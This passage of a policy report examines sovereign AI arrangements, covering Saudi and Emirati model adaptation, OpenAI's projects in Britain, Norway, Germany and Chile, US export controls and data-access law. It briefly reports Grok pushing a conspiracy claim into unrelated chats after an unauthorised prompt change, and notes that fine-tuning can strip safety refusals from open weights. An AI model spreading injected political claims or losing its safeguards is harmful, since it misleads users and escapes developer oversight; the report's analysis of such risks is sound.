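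Dependence on xAI would also expose the Saudi government to xAI's mistakes. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the model's instructions and quickly corrected it. If Grok were part of a national AI layer, a similar change could affect thousands of Saudi officials before anyone in Riyadh knew.

### Starting from someone else's weights

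A state that cannot train a frontier model and does not want to rent one can download an open-weight model and adapt it. SDAIA did this in 2024, when it built some of its earlier ALLaM models from Llama 2, a model by the American company Meta.

Language models read text in fragments called tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary of tokens suited English but split Arabic words into many small pieces, which made Arabic slow and expensive to process. SDAIA added Arabic tokens and then continued the model's pre-training on a mixture of Arabic and English, including the English so that the model wouldn't lose its ability in that language. This took far less computing power than training a new model from scratch, because Llama 2 already had general knowledge and some ability to reason.

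The UAE has done something similar with Chinese weights. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think. Its first version was a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, further trained in step-by-step reasoning. G42 had promised Washington that it would reduce its presence in China, but it could download Alibaba's model without a contract. Such models can retain political tendencies from their original training, as a later section on experiments discusses.

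Humain also runs open-weight models without building its own models on them. On 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, HUMAIN (2025) announced that it was hosting them in Saudi Arabia. They run on chips from Groq, an American company unrelated to Grok. Humain has since partnered with Together AI, an American cloud company that will offer its tools for running and training open models on Saudi machines, according to 01net's *Together AI and HUMAIN Form Strategic Partnership to Accelerate AI Infrastructure*.

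The French developer Mistral AI plans to work with Humain to build frontier models that perform well in Arabic, in a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros. Mistral promises that customers can adapt and own models "on open weights" and choose the country where the models run. If the companies do this, Humain would get Mistral's expert help and still keep a usable copy of the result.

### What independence costs

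| | ALLaM 34B | Grok | An open-weight model on Humain's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can retrain it? | Humain | xAI, unless it lets Humain do so | Humain |
| Who can see users' questions? | Humain | Whoever runs the application, and probably xAI | Humain |
| Who can forbid a use? | The Saudi state | xAI or the Saudi state | The Saudi state |
| Who can end the service? | The Saudi state | xAI, the US government or the Saudi state | The Saudi state |
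| Who supplies better versions? | Humain | xAI | The original developer, if it keeps releasing weights |

The American conditions on Humain's chips apply whichever model it runs, so the US government could still object to a particular user. But no developer can refuse a request or switch off the service when Humain runs ALLaM or the open-weight models.

One drawback of these models is that they are less capable. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest proprietary ones. ALLaM 34B and the gpt-oss models both date from August 2025, so they are further behind. The gap matters a great deal for scientific research or finding flaws in software, but much less for answering questions about pensions or checking the date on a health certificate.

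Humain also has to do its own safety work. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse some dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train those refusals away, sometimes by accident while teaching the model something else. Humain would have to test for this after every round of training and watch for misuse, which the original developer cannot see. Many of those who might misuse the model would be ordinary criminals, whom the Saudi state has good reason to stop, but nobody outside the kingdom could stop the state from misusing the model itself.

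Access to chips matters less for running Humain's current model than for training its next one. ALLaM 34B has about 34 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 68 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single Blackwell chip. Serving millions of people takes many chips, but Humain could keep a basic service going for years on those it already has. Training a model that could compete with Grok would take tens of thousands of chips, for which Humain would need American permission.

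Having both kinds of model would also weaken any limits that xAI set on Grok, because Humain could use ALLaM or an open-weight model for jobs those limits blocked. The limits would matter most for work that only a frontier model can do, which does not include searching citizens' messages for signs of dissent.

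## OpenAI's arrangements with Britain, Norway and Germany

OpenAI's arrangements with Britain, Norway and Germany mostly concern where the machines are and who handles the data. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both want models that reflect their own outlook, but these three countries are not known to have asked OpenAI for one. OpenAI announced the main projects between July and September 2025. By December 2026 it had paused the British data centre and failed to agree terms for the Norwegian one, and the German service did not appear to have opened.

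| | Promised in 2025 | Position in December 2026 | Is the model adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Data storage in the UK, and a data-centre project with 8,000 chips at first | Storage available, data centre on hold | Apparently not |
| Norway | A data centre with 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 and OpenAI as a first customer | Microsoft is renting the capacity OpenAI wanted | No |
| Germany | An AI service for public employees on a German-run cloud | No sign of a launch | Applications yes, the model apparently not |

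### Britain

The British government and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding in 2025 that included a promise to expand the country's sovereign AI capabilities, according to OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025). Such a memorandum normally doesn't commit either side to build or buy anything.

Some of it has happened. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give 2,500 employees access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The same week, OpenAI began offering to store customers' data in Britain, with the ministry as the first customer for that service. OpenAI's technology also powers Humphrey, an AI assistant for civil servants, and Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations.

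None of these seems to use a specially trained model, but officials can still shape the results through the software and instructions around the model. For example, if they set Consult to file objections under a vague heading, ministers would get a misleading picture of public opinion.

OpenAI planned Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale, a London company that builds AI data centres, so that OpenAI's models could run on British machines for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters". The first 8,000 chips would go to sites in north-east England, and the number could later grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

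OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It blamed energy costs and regulation, and promised to go ahead when conditions were right, but gave no date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) adds that the company was cutting back its spending plans before an expected stock market listing. Britain's electricity was already known to be expensive when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025, so the company's own finances may have mattered more than its statement suggested. The plans may also have been less advanced than they sounded. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, July 2026) reports the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project.

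Nscale has also had trouble with a separate supercomputer in Essex, which it originally expected to open in 2026. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported in September that the site might not get enough power for years. Microsoft, which was going to be the main tenant, has since withdrawn, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*.

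OpenAI paused Stargate UK even though the British government wanted the project. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the project was based on the memorandum, which probably gave ministers no way to make OpenAI proceed.

### Norway

Stargate Norway was a deal between companies. OpenAI announced it on 31 July 2025 with Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker, as its first European data-centre project under OpenAI for Countries. The site is near Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle, where hydropower is cheap and plentiful. Nscale (2025) promised 230 megawatts of capacity, with another 290 to follow, for "sovereign AI workloads across Europe".

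Nscale and Aker were to own the site equally. Each would commit about $500 million to a first phase of 20 megawatts, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive ‘Stargate’ datacentre in Norway*. OpenAI would be an "initial offtaker", an early customer for the computing power. It wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity" to take this role, but that wording is not a contractual commitment.

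OpenAI had wanted roughly half of the 230 megawatts, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026), but it never reached an agreement with Nscale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at the site, adding to an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. The new rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. ICT Business' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway* reports that Nscale now manages the project alone.

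These plans did not involve adapting a model for Norway, and the Norwegian state would not have been anyone's principal. It would have had the ordinary powers to tax and regulate a large data centre on its territory, and it will have the same powers over Microsoft's tenancy. OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft, so its models might still run in Narvik.

### Germany

In September 2025, SAP, Germany's largest software company, announced OpenAI for Germany, a service that would help "millions of public sector employees" with work such as managing records and analysing administrative data (SAP, 2025). SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run it in Germany on Microsoft's Azure technology, with 4,000 AI chips.

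The partners planned to build customized applications and connect AI agents to existing office procedures. Sam Altman promised to respect "German values of trust and safety", but the announcement contains no plan to retrain the model. A German ministry would presumably shape the service through operator instructions and its own documents.

SAP and OpenAI planned to launch the service in 2026, but neither appears to have announced its launch by December. Delos Cloud, the platform it is meant to run on, seems to be further along. The consulting firm Sopra Steria became a partner in June to help public bodies move to Delos Cloud, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (2026).

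It is also unclear whether the federal government has agreed to buy the service. A list of ministers' meetings in the Bundestag's *Treffen der Bundesregierung mit außereuropäischen Tech-Unternehmen* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still discussing government adoption of AI with the digital ministry in January 2026.

### Data residency, local inference and a local copy of the weights

Companies use "sovereign" for three different technical arrangements. Suppose a justice ministry official pastes a witness statement into an AI service and asks for a summary.

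With **data residency**, the service stores the statement and the summary inside the country. The model may still run abroad, in which case the service sends the text there and gets the answer back. OpenAI's British offer covers storage, and the company kept it separate from Stargate UK, which was meant to provide the local machines.

With **local inference**, the machine that processes the statement is also inside the country, but the developer can still prevent others from accessing the weights, as OpenAI presumably does in the UAE. Stargate UK would probably have worked this way.

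A ministry or contractor that has **a local copy of the weights** holds a file it can open, and runs the model without the developer's involvement. OpenAI offers this only for its open-weight models. RWTH Aachen University's *KI:Inferenz.nrw Launches Offering for Universities in North Rhine-Westphalia* (2026) reports that the university was testing several open models for German universities in early 2026 in response to growing demand for models that run locally. A university computing centre can therefore have more control over its model than a ministry that signs up for OpenAI for Germany, although the model will be weaker.

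| | Data residency | Local inference | Local copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the text stored? | In the country | Usually in the country, but this needs its own promise | Wherever the holder chooses |
| Where does the model run? | Possibly abroad | In the country | Wherever the holder chooses |
| Who can retrain the model? | The developer | The developer | The holder |
| Can the developer end the service? | Yes | Yes | No |
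| Could the developer have the text to hand over? | Yes | Yes, if it runs the service or keeps logs | No, unless the holder sends it |

The last row matters because of American law.

### What American law can reach

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, settled a dispute over whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. Under the act, a company subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. So if OpenAI stores a British official's conversations on a server in London, a US court can order OpenAI to hand them over. Stargate UK would not have changed this, because OpenAI would still have been subject to US jurisdiction even though the building was subject to Britain's.

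The CLOUD Act works through orders for particular data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is broader, because a special court approves a whole programme of surveillance and intelligence agencies can then collect foreigners' communications through American providers without individual court orders, according to a legal briefing for Swiss authorities on Mondaq. Section 702 is probably the greater worry for a foreign ministry, whose files are more likely to interest American intelligence agencies than criminal investigators.

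The German interior ministry asked legal scholars at the University of Cologne how far American authorities' powers to access data extend. The scholars concluded that these powers are far-reaching, even for data in European data centres, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*.

The legal power to obtain European government files does not mean that American officials routinely read them. The Swiss briefing argues that a general ban on American clouds would be an overreaction, because constitutional limits and other safeguards restrict CLOUD Act orders. That argument is fair for criminal investigations but less reassuring for Section 702, where there are no target-specific orders for a company to contest.

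A company that receives an American order may also face a conflict with European law, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities. Gerlach and Macher (2019), in *CLOUD Act’s Potential Impact on the GDPR*, call this a "familiar dilemma" for providers, since obeying one government can mean disobeying the other. An expert opinion for Germany's data protection authorities, which a law firm summarises on JD Supra, found that a company cannot refuse a Section 702 demand by invoking the GDPR.

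### Encryption and local operating companies

Encryption is one answer to this problem, because a cloud company can hand over only encrypted data if the customer holds the only key. Microsoft has added sovereignty controls to its European cloud several times, most recently in October 2026. Heise online's *Neue Instrumente für Firmen* (2026) reported at the time that experts remained sceptical because of American law.

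Encryption protects stored files better than it protects text sent to an AI model, because the service must decrypt a witness statement before the model can summarise it. Protected memory in the chip can hide the text from the people who run the machine during processing, but the customer then has to trust the chip and its software. US authorities can order the developer to hand over any readable logs it keeps afterwards.

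Switching off the logs would give a ministry some protection from American agencies but, as in the UAE, would make it harder for OpenAI to notice if the ministry misused the model. A deal therefore cannot easily provide both complete secrecy for a state and an outside watchdog for its citizens.

The other answer is to have a local company run the service, as Bleu does in France. Microsoft calls this a national partner cloud, according to BASTA!'s *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud* (2026). In Germany, Delos operates the cloud using Microsoft's technology. If Microsoft and OpenAI really have no access to the data, an American order to either company should produce no data. This is much stronger protection than data residency, but it has three weak points.

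First, a cloud needs updates, and the German government told parliament in 2024 that Delos could not manage them without a technical connection to Microsoft (Bundestag, *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung*, 2024). A software supplier could in principle deliver a harmful update, perhaps under orders. Delos can inspect updates before installing them, but checking millions of lines of another company's code is difficult.

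Second, SAP is German, but it trades on the New York Stock Exchange and has American customers. The opinion for the data protection authorities suggests that US courts arguably could not reach a foreign parent company with no American presence, but SAP has one. An American court would still have to decide whether SAP controls data that its subsidiary holds for German ministries.

Third, neither SAP nor OpenAI has made clear who would hold the keys to the model's weights, or whether OpenAI would see any of the conversations. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* raised the CLOUD Act problem as soon as the companies announced the service. The answer to that problem depends more on these details than on the operator's nationality.

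The German federal government could gain more independence by running an open-weight model on the "Bundescloud", which its own IT centre operates in its own data centres. That would remove the American operator, but it would also rule out using OpenAI's best models.

### What parliaments, courts and regulators can demand

In Germany, a government that controls a model must also answer to other parts of the state. Much of what is publicly known about Delos comes from the government's replies to written questions from members of the Bundestag, the German parliament. In a 2024 reply to left-wing members, the government disclosed the update connection and confirmed that officials were still checking whether Delos met their security requirements. A member could also submit a written question asking what instructions a ministry had given its chatbot.

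The government's answers to parliament give only a partial picture. The 2026 list shows that Chancellor Friedrich Merz met OpenAI's chief executive on 24 September 2025, at the company's request, but the government keeps no minutes of such conversations and warned that the list might be incomplete. In 2024, the foreign intelligence service refused to disclose its meetings with Microsoft even in classified form, saying the information could endanger the state's interests. Parliament might therefore learn almost nothing about an assistant for intelligence officers, even if it learns a lot about one for pension officials.

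**Freedom of information laws** also let outsiders request records, so a record of what officials ask a model can become a check on those officials. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* used such a request in 2025 to obtain ChatGPT conversations of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The Cologne opinion also became public through a request, with some passages redacted.

Procurement law gives companies a reason to enforce the rules. The German government has to put its framework contracts for Microsoft products out to tender, and a losing bidder can challenge the result. In 2022 a German procurement tribunal ruled against a bid that relied on the European subsidiary of an American cloud company. The tribunal found that the subsidiary's contract breached the GDPR by allowing its parent to access the data if a binding official order required it, according to Orrick's *Can European Subsidiaries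 of U.S. Cloud Providers No Longer Provide IT Services* (2022). A higher court in Karlsruhe overturned the ruling within months, holding that a public buyer may normally rely on a bidder's promises about data, but the challenge had still forced the buyer to defend its choice in public.

German federal authorities should also give priority to open source when they buy new software, under a law that took effect in July 2024. This favours open models over OpenAI's proprietary ones, but a ministry could still argue that no open model is good enough.

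The contracts can contain a "no-spy clause", in which the supplier guarantees that its software has no hidden functions. The government acknowledged in 2024 that such a clause cannot prevent a breach and mainly lets the government claim compensation afterwards. It knew of no case in which it had collected a contractual penalty.

Data protection authorities can investigate a ministry's service and order the ministry to stop processing personal data unlawfully. They could ask where citizens' questions go, who reads them and how long the logs are kept. Their powers apply much less to a chatbot's political slant, which may involve no personal data.

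Courts can deal with some kinds of slant. In 2022 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Angela Merkel had violated an opposition party's right to equal treatment with remarks she made as chancellor, which the government had also published on its websites. A ministry chatbot that attacked an opposition party would probably violate the same principle. OpenAI's *Model Spec* might allow a ministry to instruct its chatbot to do so, since operators can give a model a point of view. German law could therefore restrict the ministry more tightly than the *Model Spec* does.

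### A democracy and a monarchy as principals

A German ministry and an Emirati one have the same authority over the model, because both give instructions as operators and OpenAI's published order of authority does not rank elected governments above unelected ones. The model also cannot reliably determine whether an instruction is lawful in the country it comes from.

A democratic state differs from the UAE as a principal because no single office has the last word. In Germany, a court can strike down a minister's instruction, members of parliament can expose it, and voters can replace the government that wrote it. The party in command of the model may later have to obey one of the others. In the UAE, the ruling families appoint the government and the federal parliament is largely advisory, so a ministry's instructions are more likely to stand for as long as the rulers want them to.

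This is arguably only a matter of degree. The UAE has courts, and its government has its own reasons to run an efficient and predictable permit system, while an elected government with a large majority can weaken the bodies meant to check it. Democratic checks are also slow. A chatbot could give millions of slanted answers before a German court ruled on it, and nobody will sue over an instruction they don't know about. Estonia's decision to put some protections for its school pilot into contracts looks sensible because a contract applies from the first day.

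These objections show that the checks can fail, but a citizen who finds that a German government chatbot is biased can still complain to several bodies independent of the ministry. Those bodies have little power over the other parties to the deal. The Bundestag can question a German minister about Delos, but it can't force OpenAI to keep supplying models or an American judge to withdraw an order.

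## The American programme for exporting AI and what Washington can withhold

The US government both promotes and restricts AI exports. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for selling complete American AI systems abroad. The order is meant to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, which mostly means China.

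Abrams, in *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, gives the launch date as 21 October, the day of the deadline. But in March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion". Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and Commerce named the first 33 successful groups on 16 November.

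By then the American AI Exports Program had become the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a later executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence", according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the new name does not imply that any exported technology is superhuman.

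### What a package contains

Applicants had to form a consortium and offer a "full-stack" package, which covers five layers. The detailed rules come from the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package for a foreign health ministry might look like this:

| Layer | What the ministry might get | Main limit on suppliers |
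|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers and cloud services | Normally at least 51% American content by value |
| Data | Software that cleans and labels medical records | No company from, or controlled by, a "country of concern" |
| Models | A language model | Owner must normally be at least 51% American |
| Security | Protection against hackers | Same as for data |
| Applications | A program that summarises patients' notes | Same as for data |

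A consortium may include a foreign-owned open-weight model if an American company adapts and supports it, but Commerce will not accept one from a developer in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. This excludes Chinese models, which are the strongest open-weight ones. It is unclear how Commerce would treat a model like the first K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university and G42 built on Alibaba's weights.

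One company, the **anchor member**, leads each consortium, submits the proposal and deals with the government. It must be an American company without a foreign parent. Other members can be foreign, and in exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the model or most of the hardware. The Commerce Department calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". It can do this only in packages for its own country, and only if the commerce secretary decides that including it serves the American national interest. Humain could therefore supply ALLaM, the Saudi state's own model, in an American package for Saudi Arabia, but only with the secretary's approval.

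The call has no rules on how far a buyer may adapt a model, or on what happens to a service if relations between the two governments break down. The companies and their customers have to settle both points in each contract.

### What selection brings

Industry groups submitted 78 applications. The 33 successful consortia have only 19 anchor companies because some companies lead several, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The anchors include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI.

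American commercial diplomats can now offer foreign buyers the packages from what officials call a "menu". The government may also introduce a consortium to foreign officials, review its export licence applications sooner and refer it to federal agencies that provide loans or insurance. The International Trade Administration promises each package at least one of these benefits, when officials consider it in the American interest. The Commerce Department is also setting up a centre in San Francisco, near many of the companies, as their first point of contact for exports.

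A selected consortium is not guaranteed a licence or a loan, and no foreign government has to buy anything. The Commerce Department can still support a rival consortium, or a company outside the programme, for the same contract.

One of the packages comes from the business software company Salesforce. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, reports that Salesforce's AI agents run on its own models and on models from other companies. A ministry that bought this package might therefore have Salesforce between it and the model's developer. If the model refused a request, the ministry would have to complain to Salesforce, which might be no more able to retrain the model than the ministry is.

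A second route opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form for a single deal. They need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This would suit most of the arrangements described so far better than the full package, since few governments buy all five layers at once.

### OpenAI for Chile

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum with Sam Altman in California on 16 November, the day Commerce named the 33 consortia. OpenAI announced it the next day as a partnership that the exports programme supports. The memorandum covers training for civil servants, help for start-ups and the ministry's paperwork, but it is non-binding and commits nobody to invest or buy.

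A joint team will set the goals and write a first work plan, according to Constantin. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first stage is free for Chile but that public bodies will have to pay for specific projects.

The American programme's contribution is unclear. The memorandum involves no data centre, so it needs no chip licence, and neither side has mentioned American financing. The programme's help was probably diplomatic. A training agreement is a modest early result for a programme that set out to sell complete AI systems, though it could lead to sales.

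The agreement was controversial in Chile within days. CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026) reports that the head of the opposition party Frente Amplio accused Lincolao of signing behind the country's back without making clear how personal data would be protected. Members of parliament asked why she had chosen OpenAI. The comptroller general, who checks the legality of government decisions, gave the ministry ten days to hand over information about the memorandum.

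Lincolao replied that the memorandum does not involve sharing data or buying services, and that the government would put any later purchase out to tender. That protects Chile legally, but OpenAI would enter the tender with an advantage, because by then it would have trained the officials and helped choose the projects. The minister also rejected the charge of dependence on foreign technology, saying that Chile was working with several partners. The same week, she announced an agreement with the voice AI company ElevenLabs.

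Nobody can yet say who would control an OpenAI service in Chile, because the partners have left the uses, the resources and the terms of access to the technology for later agreements. Those agreements would have to settle who could read officials' conversations with the model and whether OpenAI could withdraw it. Chile's bargaining position is probably strongest now, while it can still walk away without disrupting any public service.

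### Would companies have made these deals anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They published this in June, before Commerce had chosen anyone, but later events give them some support. OpenAI was already signing up countries before the order existed. Salesforce told Stan's outlet that its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. Chile was hardly a difficult market either, since the International Trade Administration's *Chile Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that 78% of Chilean companies already use AI or are exploring it.

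The selection rules do little to prevent this. They set no limit on the number of packages, and they do not require an applicant for the standing menu to name a buyer. Commerce considers a proposal stronger if American involvement could change a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern, but it can select packages for any market.

The administration argues that American companies are competing with Chinese ones to supply the infrastructure that other countries will use for decades. William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible for the programme, wants that infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). The programme could make a real difference in poorer countries, which may need American loans to afford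 a data centre, and in countries where companies would otherwise wait months for a chip licence. A fair test would be whether a government that was about to buy Chinese AI bought an American package instead. There is no such evidence yet, because the first packages are only weeks old.

In the same announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack", and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that the United States would lead the future of AI. Both can be true only if "sovereign" has a weak meaning. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, calls the Gulf states' sovereignty "hybrid" because they pay for and host the infrastructure while American companies often keep control of the cloud software, the models and access to chips. He warns that without good oversight and lasting American leverage, the deals could become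 American "in name only". For some American strategists, then, a large part of the deals' purpose is to create the dependence that worries host governments.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The United States also wants its partners to take sides. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure supplies of AI models, chips and the minerals that chips depend on. Nine countries signed the original declaration, and a meeting in June 2026 brought the total to 24 signatories, including Chile and the European Union. *AI Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026) summarises the original idea as "market access for all, frontier access for allies", meaning that anyone can buy consumer products but US allies get preference for the best chips and computing power.

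Members get a share in joint AI investments, and the coalition encourages them to coordinate their export controls. In August 2026 the State Department also launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026). None of this is binding, so a member can sign the declaration and still work with China.

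Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then joined China's rival AI framework. It has minerals that chipmakers need, and American export controls had already made it wait a long time for a supercomputer, so it had good reasons to keep both options open.

Reuters then obtained a draft State Department letter that appears to be a response. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as addressed to the 35 signatories of the "AI Opportunity Statement", a looser June declaration of aims shared with the United States. The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that the signatories cannot belong to both camps, but it does not name China.

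Reuters could not establish when the United States would send the letter or whether the text would change, and the State Department refused to comment. It is unclear whether the United States has sent it since. The reported text also does not specify what would happen to a country that ignored it. The US government has several ways to punish such a country, some much better tested than others.

### What Washington could withhold

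Washington can withhold AI under two main bodies of law. Export control law, mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send controlled goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sanctions law, mainly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president declare a national emergency and forbid Americans to deal with a particular foreign person, company or government.

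**Chips** are the most familiar means of pressure. The U.S. Department of Commerce has refused export licences, delayed them and attached conditions to them. On 23 November 2026 it agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI, and the rest for American companies' data centres there. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists conditions on physical access, remote access and checks on customers. Spreading the exports over two years should help the United States enforce these conditions, because Qatar will want the later chips.

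Commerce tightened its rules on chip exports in the same week that it named its 33 export consortia. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule makes it easier for these countries to host computing power than to own it. A Brazilian company that wants its own AI chips must wait for a decision in Washington, while an American cloud company can install the same chips in São Paulo and rent them out.

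Under the November rule, a data centre also needs a licence to start selling large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if it bought the chips years earlier. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under export control law.

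The legal basis for withholding **model access** is less settled. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful proprietary models. The government never enforced it, and the November rule rescinded it.

The Commerce Department can still act against a single company. Its regulations let officials tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. The department used this power in 2022 to stop Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China before it published general rules. It is unclear whether the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models relied on the same power, but the directive showed that the US government can cut off foreign users of a frontier model at very short notice.

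Lawyers could argue about whether a foreign official who uses a model over the internet has received an export, because the weights never leave America. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud access to software as a service, not an export. A state that insists on running the model on its own soil needs the weights sent there, which may give American officials a firmer legal basis for stopping the arrangement.

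**Updates** fall under the same laws, because a new version of a model is new software. The best precedent is Huawei's phones. In May 2019 Commerce added the Chinese company to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, but a temporary licence covered updates to existing ones until August 2020. The old phones kept working, but Huawei lost many of its customers outside China.

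A ministry in Huawei's position might keep its old model while other countries moved on to better ones. So far the United States has not publicly cut off a partner in a sovereign AI deal from newer models. The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, since the government approved the first recipients, but it is unclear whether OpenAI legally had to seek that approval.

**Support** includes repairs, security fixes and the engineers who keep a cluster running. Export control law restricts some of the help Americans can give abroad. In October 2022 Commerce began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and equipment companies withdrew staff within days. Sanctions can go much further, banning almost any service to the person or organisation they name. If OpenAI's local machines need regular permission from its servers to unlock the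 model, as seems likely, a ban on support could end the service.

Private contracts add further pressure. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a security agreement that provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE.

American officials may rarely need to withhold anything formally. OpenAI says it consults US agencies, including those responsible for export controls, about its international partnerships. If an official objected to part of a deal during these consultations, OpenAI could quietly drop that part, and the host government might never learn why.

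### Two precedents from Microsoft

In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, explaining that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. No American order required this, and the customer was the military of a close American ally.

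The case shows that a developer can enforce its rules against a powerful state, but it gives little reason for confidence in monitoring. Microsoft acted after journalists exposed the practice. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts and payments, because it did not look at the customer's content. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands. OpenAI would have similar difficulty monitoring a ministry whose conversations it had agreed not to keep.

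In the other case, the pressure came from the US government. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to a Swiss provider.

Who disconnected him remains in dispute. Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection. The court's own staff may therefore have closed his account to protect everyone else's. In either case, the sanctions put the whole court's software at risk even though they named only him.

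The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from a company owned by the German government. A ministry that lost access to a frontier model could similarly switch to an open-weight model, but it would notice the difference far more than it would notice a new email program.

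## Experiments on whether a state's line shows in a model's answers

Researchers can test for a political line by asking different models the same questions, or asking one model in different languages, and comparing the answers. They have done this many times with Chinese models and a few times with models built in the Gulf. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a model that an American company adapted for a foreign government, but the existing experiments give some idea of what one might find.

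A state's line can reach the user by four routes. The UAE could use three of them for its own ChatGPT: post-training, operator instructions and output filters. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a filter for Arabic models that takes account of culture as well as safety. The fourth route is training data, where the model learns from web text that the state wrote or stripped of criticism. This can happen without the developer intending it or knowing about it.

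To tell the routes apart, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others still, which is difficult with a commercial product.

### Refusals in Chinese models

China is the clearest case of a state telling developers what to restrict. Since August 2023 its rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service that could shape public opinion.

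Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* tested nine models, four Chinese and five American, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. Pan and Xu generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

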